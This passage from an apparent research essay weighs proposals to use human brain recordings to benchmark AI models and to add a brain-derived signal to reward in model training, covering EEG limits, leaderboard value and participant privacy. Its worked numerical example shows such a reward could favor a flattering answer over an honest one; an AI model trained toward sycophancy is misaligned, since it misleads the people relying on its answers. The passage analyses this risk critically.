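The case for brain data on valuation therefore rests on information that behavior can't fully provide, above all whether two systems that make the same choices arrive at them in similar ways. Behavior can provide some evidence on this, especially when researchers put a system in unfamiliar situations. But judging whether findings about human motivation apply to a network seems to require at least some data on how motivation works inside the human brain.

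Donoso makes a more ambitious claim, that brain activity holds information about human values that could improve a model's training. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. Donoso would add a signal B from the valuation regions to the predicted rating r. The training reward would then be r + αB, where α sets how much the brain signal counts, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Donoso says that adding scalp electrodes (EEG) to rating sessions companies already pay for would raise costs only slightly.

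This has two problems. First, EEG mainly records the cortex, so the cheap version would miss the ventral striatum and the dopamine neurons. Second, activity in the valuation regions reflects what a person enjoys as well as what they would endorse. Suppose an honest answer has a rating of 0.8 and a brain signal of 0.2, while a flattering one has a rating of 0.7 and a signal of 0.6. If the brain signal is weighted by an α of 0.5, the totals are 0.9 and 1.0 (ignoring the penalty), and training would favor flattery. Mineault and colleagues are more careful, hoping to identify human reward functions and leave out undesirable parts such as sycophancy.

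Donoso doesn't claim that existing data are sufficient, and suggests starting with models that predict brain activity before collecting new data. There is little evidence so far. Donoso mentions one recent success, in which EEG signals helped match generated images to people's preferences. Mineault and colleagues cite an attempt to train language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions. The training had no effect, perhaps because there was too little data.

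Recordings also become less useful for benchmarking a model once they have been used to train it. If a developer has trained a model to reproduce someone's orbitofrontal activity, a high score on that person's data is weak evidence that the model would have resembled a brain without that training. The benchmark would need to test models on offers, and preferably on people, whose recordings nobody outside the platform can download.

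Keeping these data private would also protect the participants. Donoso notes that brain activity is highly personal and that AI models trained on it would almost certainly require stronger consent procedures than existing models do. A record of what one person wanted in 10,000 situations, together with scans of her brain, seems more sensitive than a record of how she responded to photographs.

### Whether a leaderboard would be premature

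Even with good data, a public ranking might not be very useful yet. Mineault and colleagues plotted the scores of submitted models on nine of Brain-Score's vision datasets and found almost no improvement in six years. They suggest that the models may be too similar, the scores may not distinguish well between them, or the scores may be too noisy. All three problems could be worse for valuation, where the signal is weaker and researchers have fewer candidate models.

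In one example from language, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. If some of the best recordings available can't distinguish such different objectives, a first valuation benchmark probably couldn't identify a network's objective either.

Mineault and colleagues still want benchmarks, but new ones designed from the start to tell models apart, with enough training data to fit those models properly. Many of the standard neural datasets are more than a decade old and were collected for other purposes. Researchers can also add later tests, such as the cross-region comparison from *Only Brains Align with Brains*, which works with any measure of alignment.

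Others might object that the dataset would record the wrong parts of the brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose view Mineault and colleagues summarise, divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex and much of the striatum, and a part that steers it with innate drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his view, the adult learning system is too complex to understand directly, so researchers should study the drives that shaped it. If he is right, the proposed recordings would mostly capture what the brain has learned and miss those drives. This is a good argument for including the hypothalamus in the animal recordings, particularly around eating and drinking. It is a weaker argument for skipping the cortex, since a language model's preferences are also learned.

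The objection about timing applies more to the ranking than to the data. Researchers could scan two people for ten sessions each and score a dozen open models, several versions with random weights, and the simple baselines. If no trained model beat the baselines in the valuation regions, or if the models ranked differently for each person, the researchers could still publish the recordings without the ranking.
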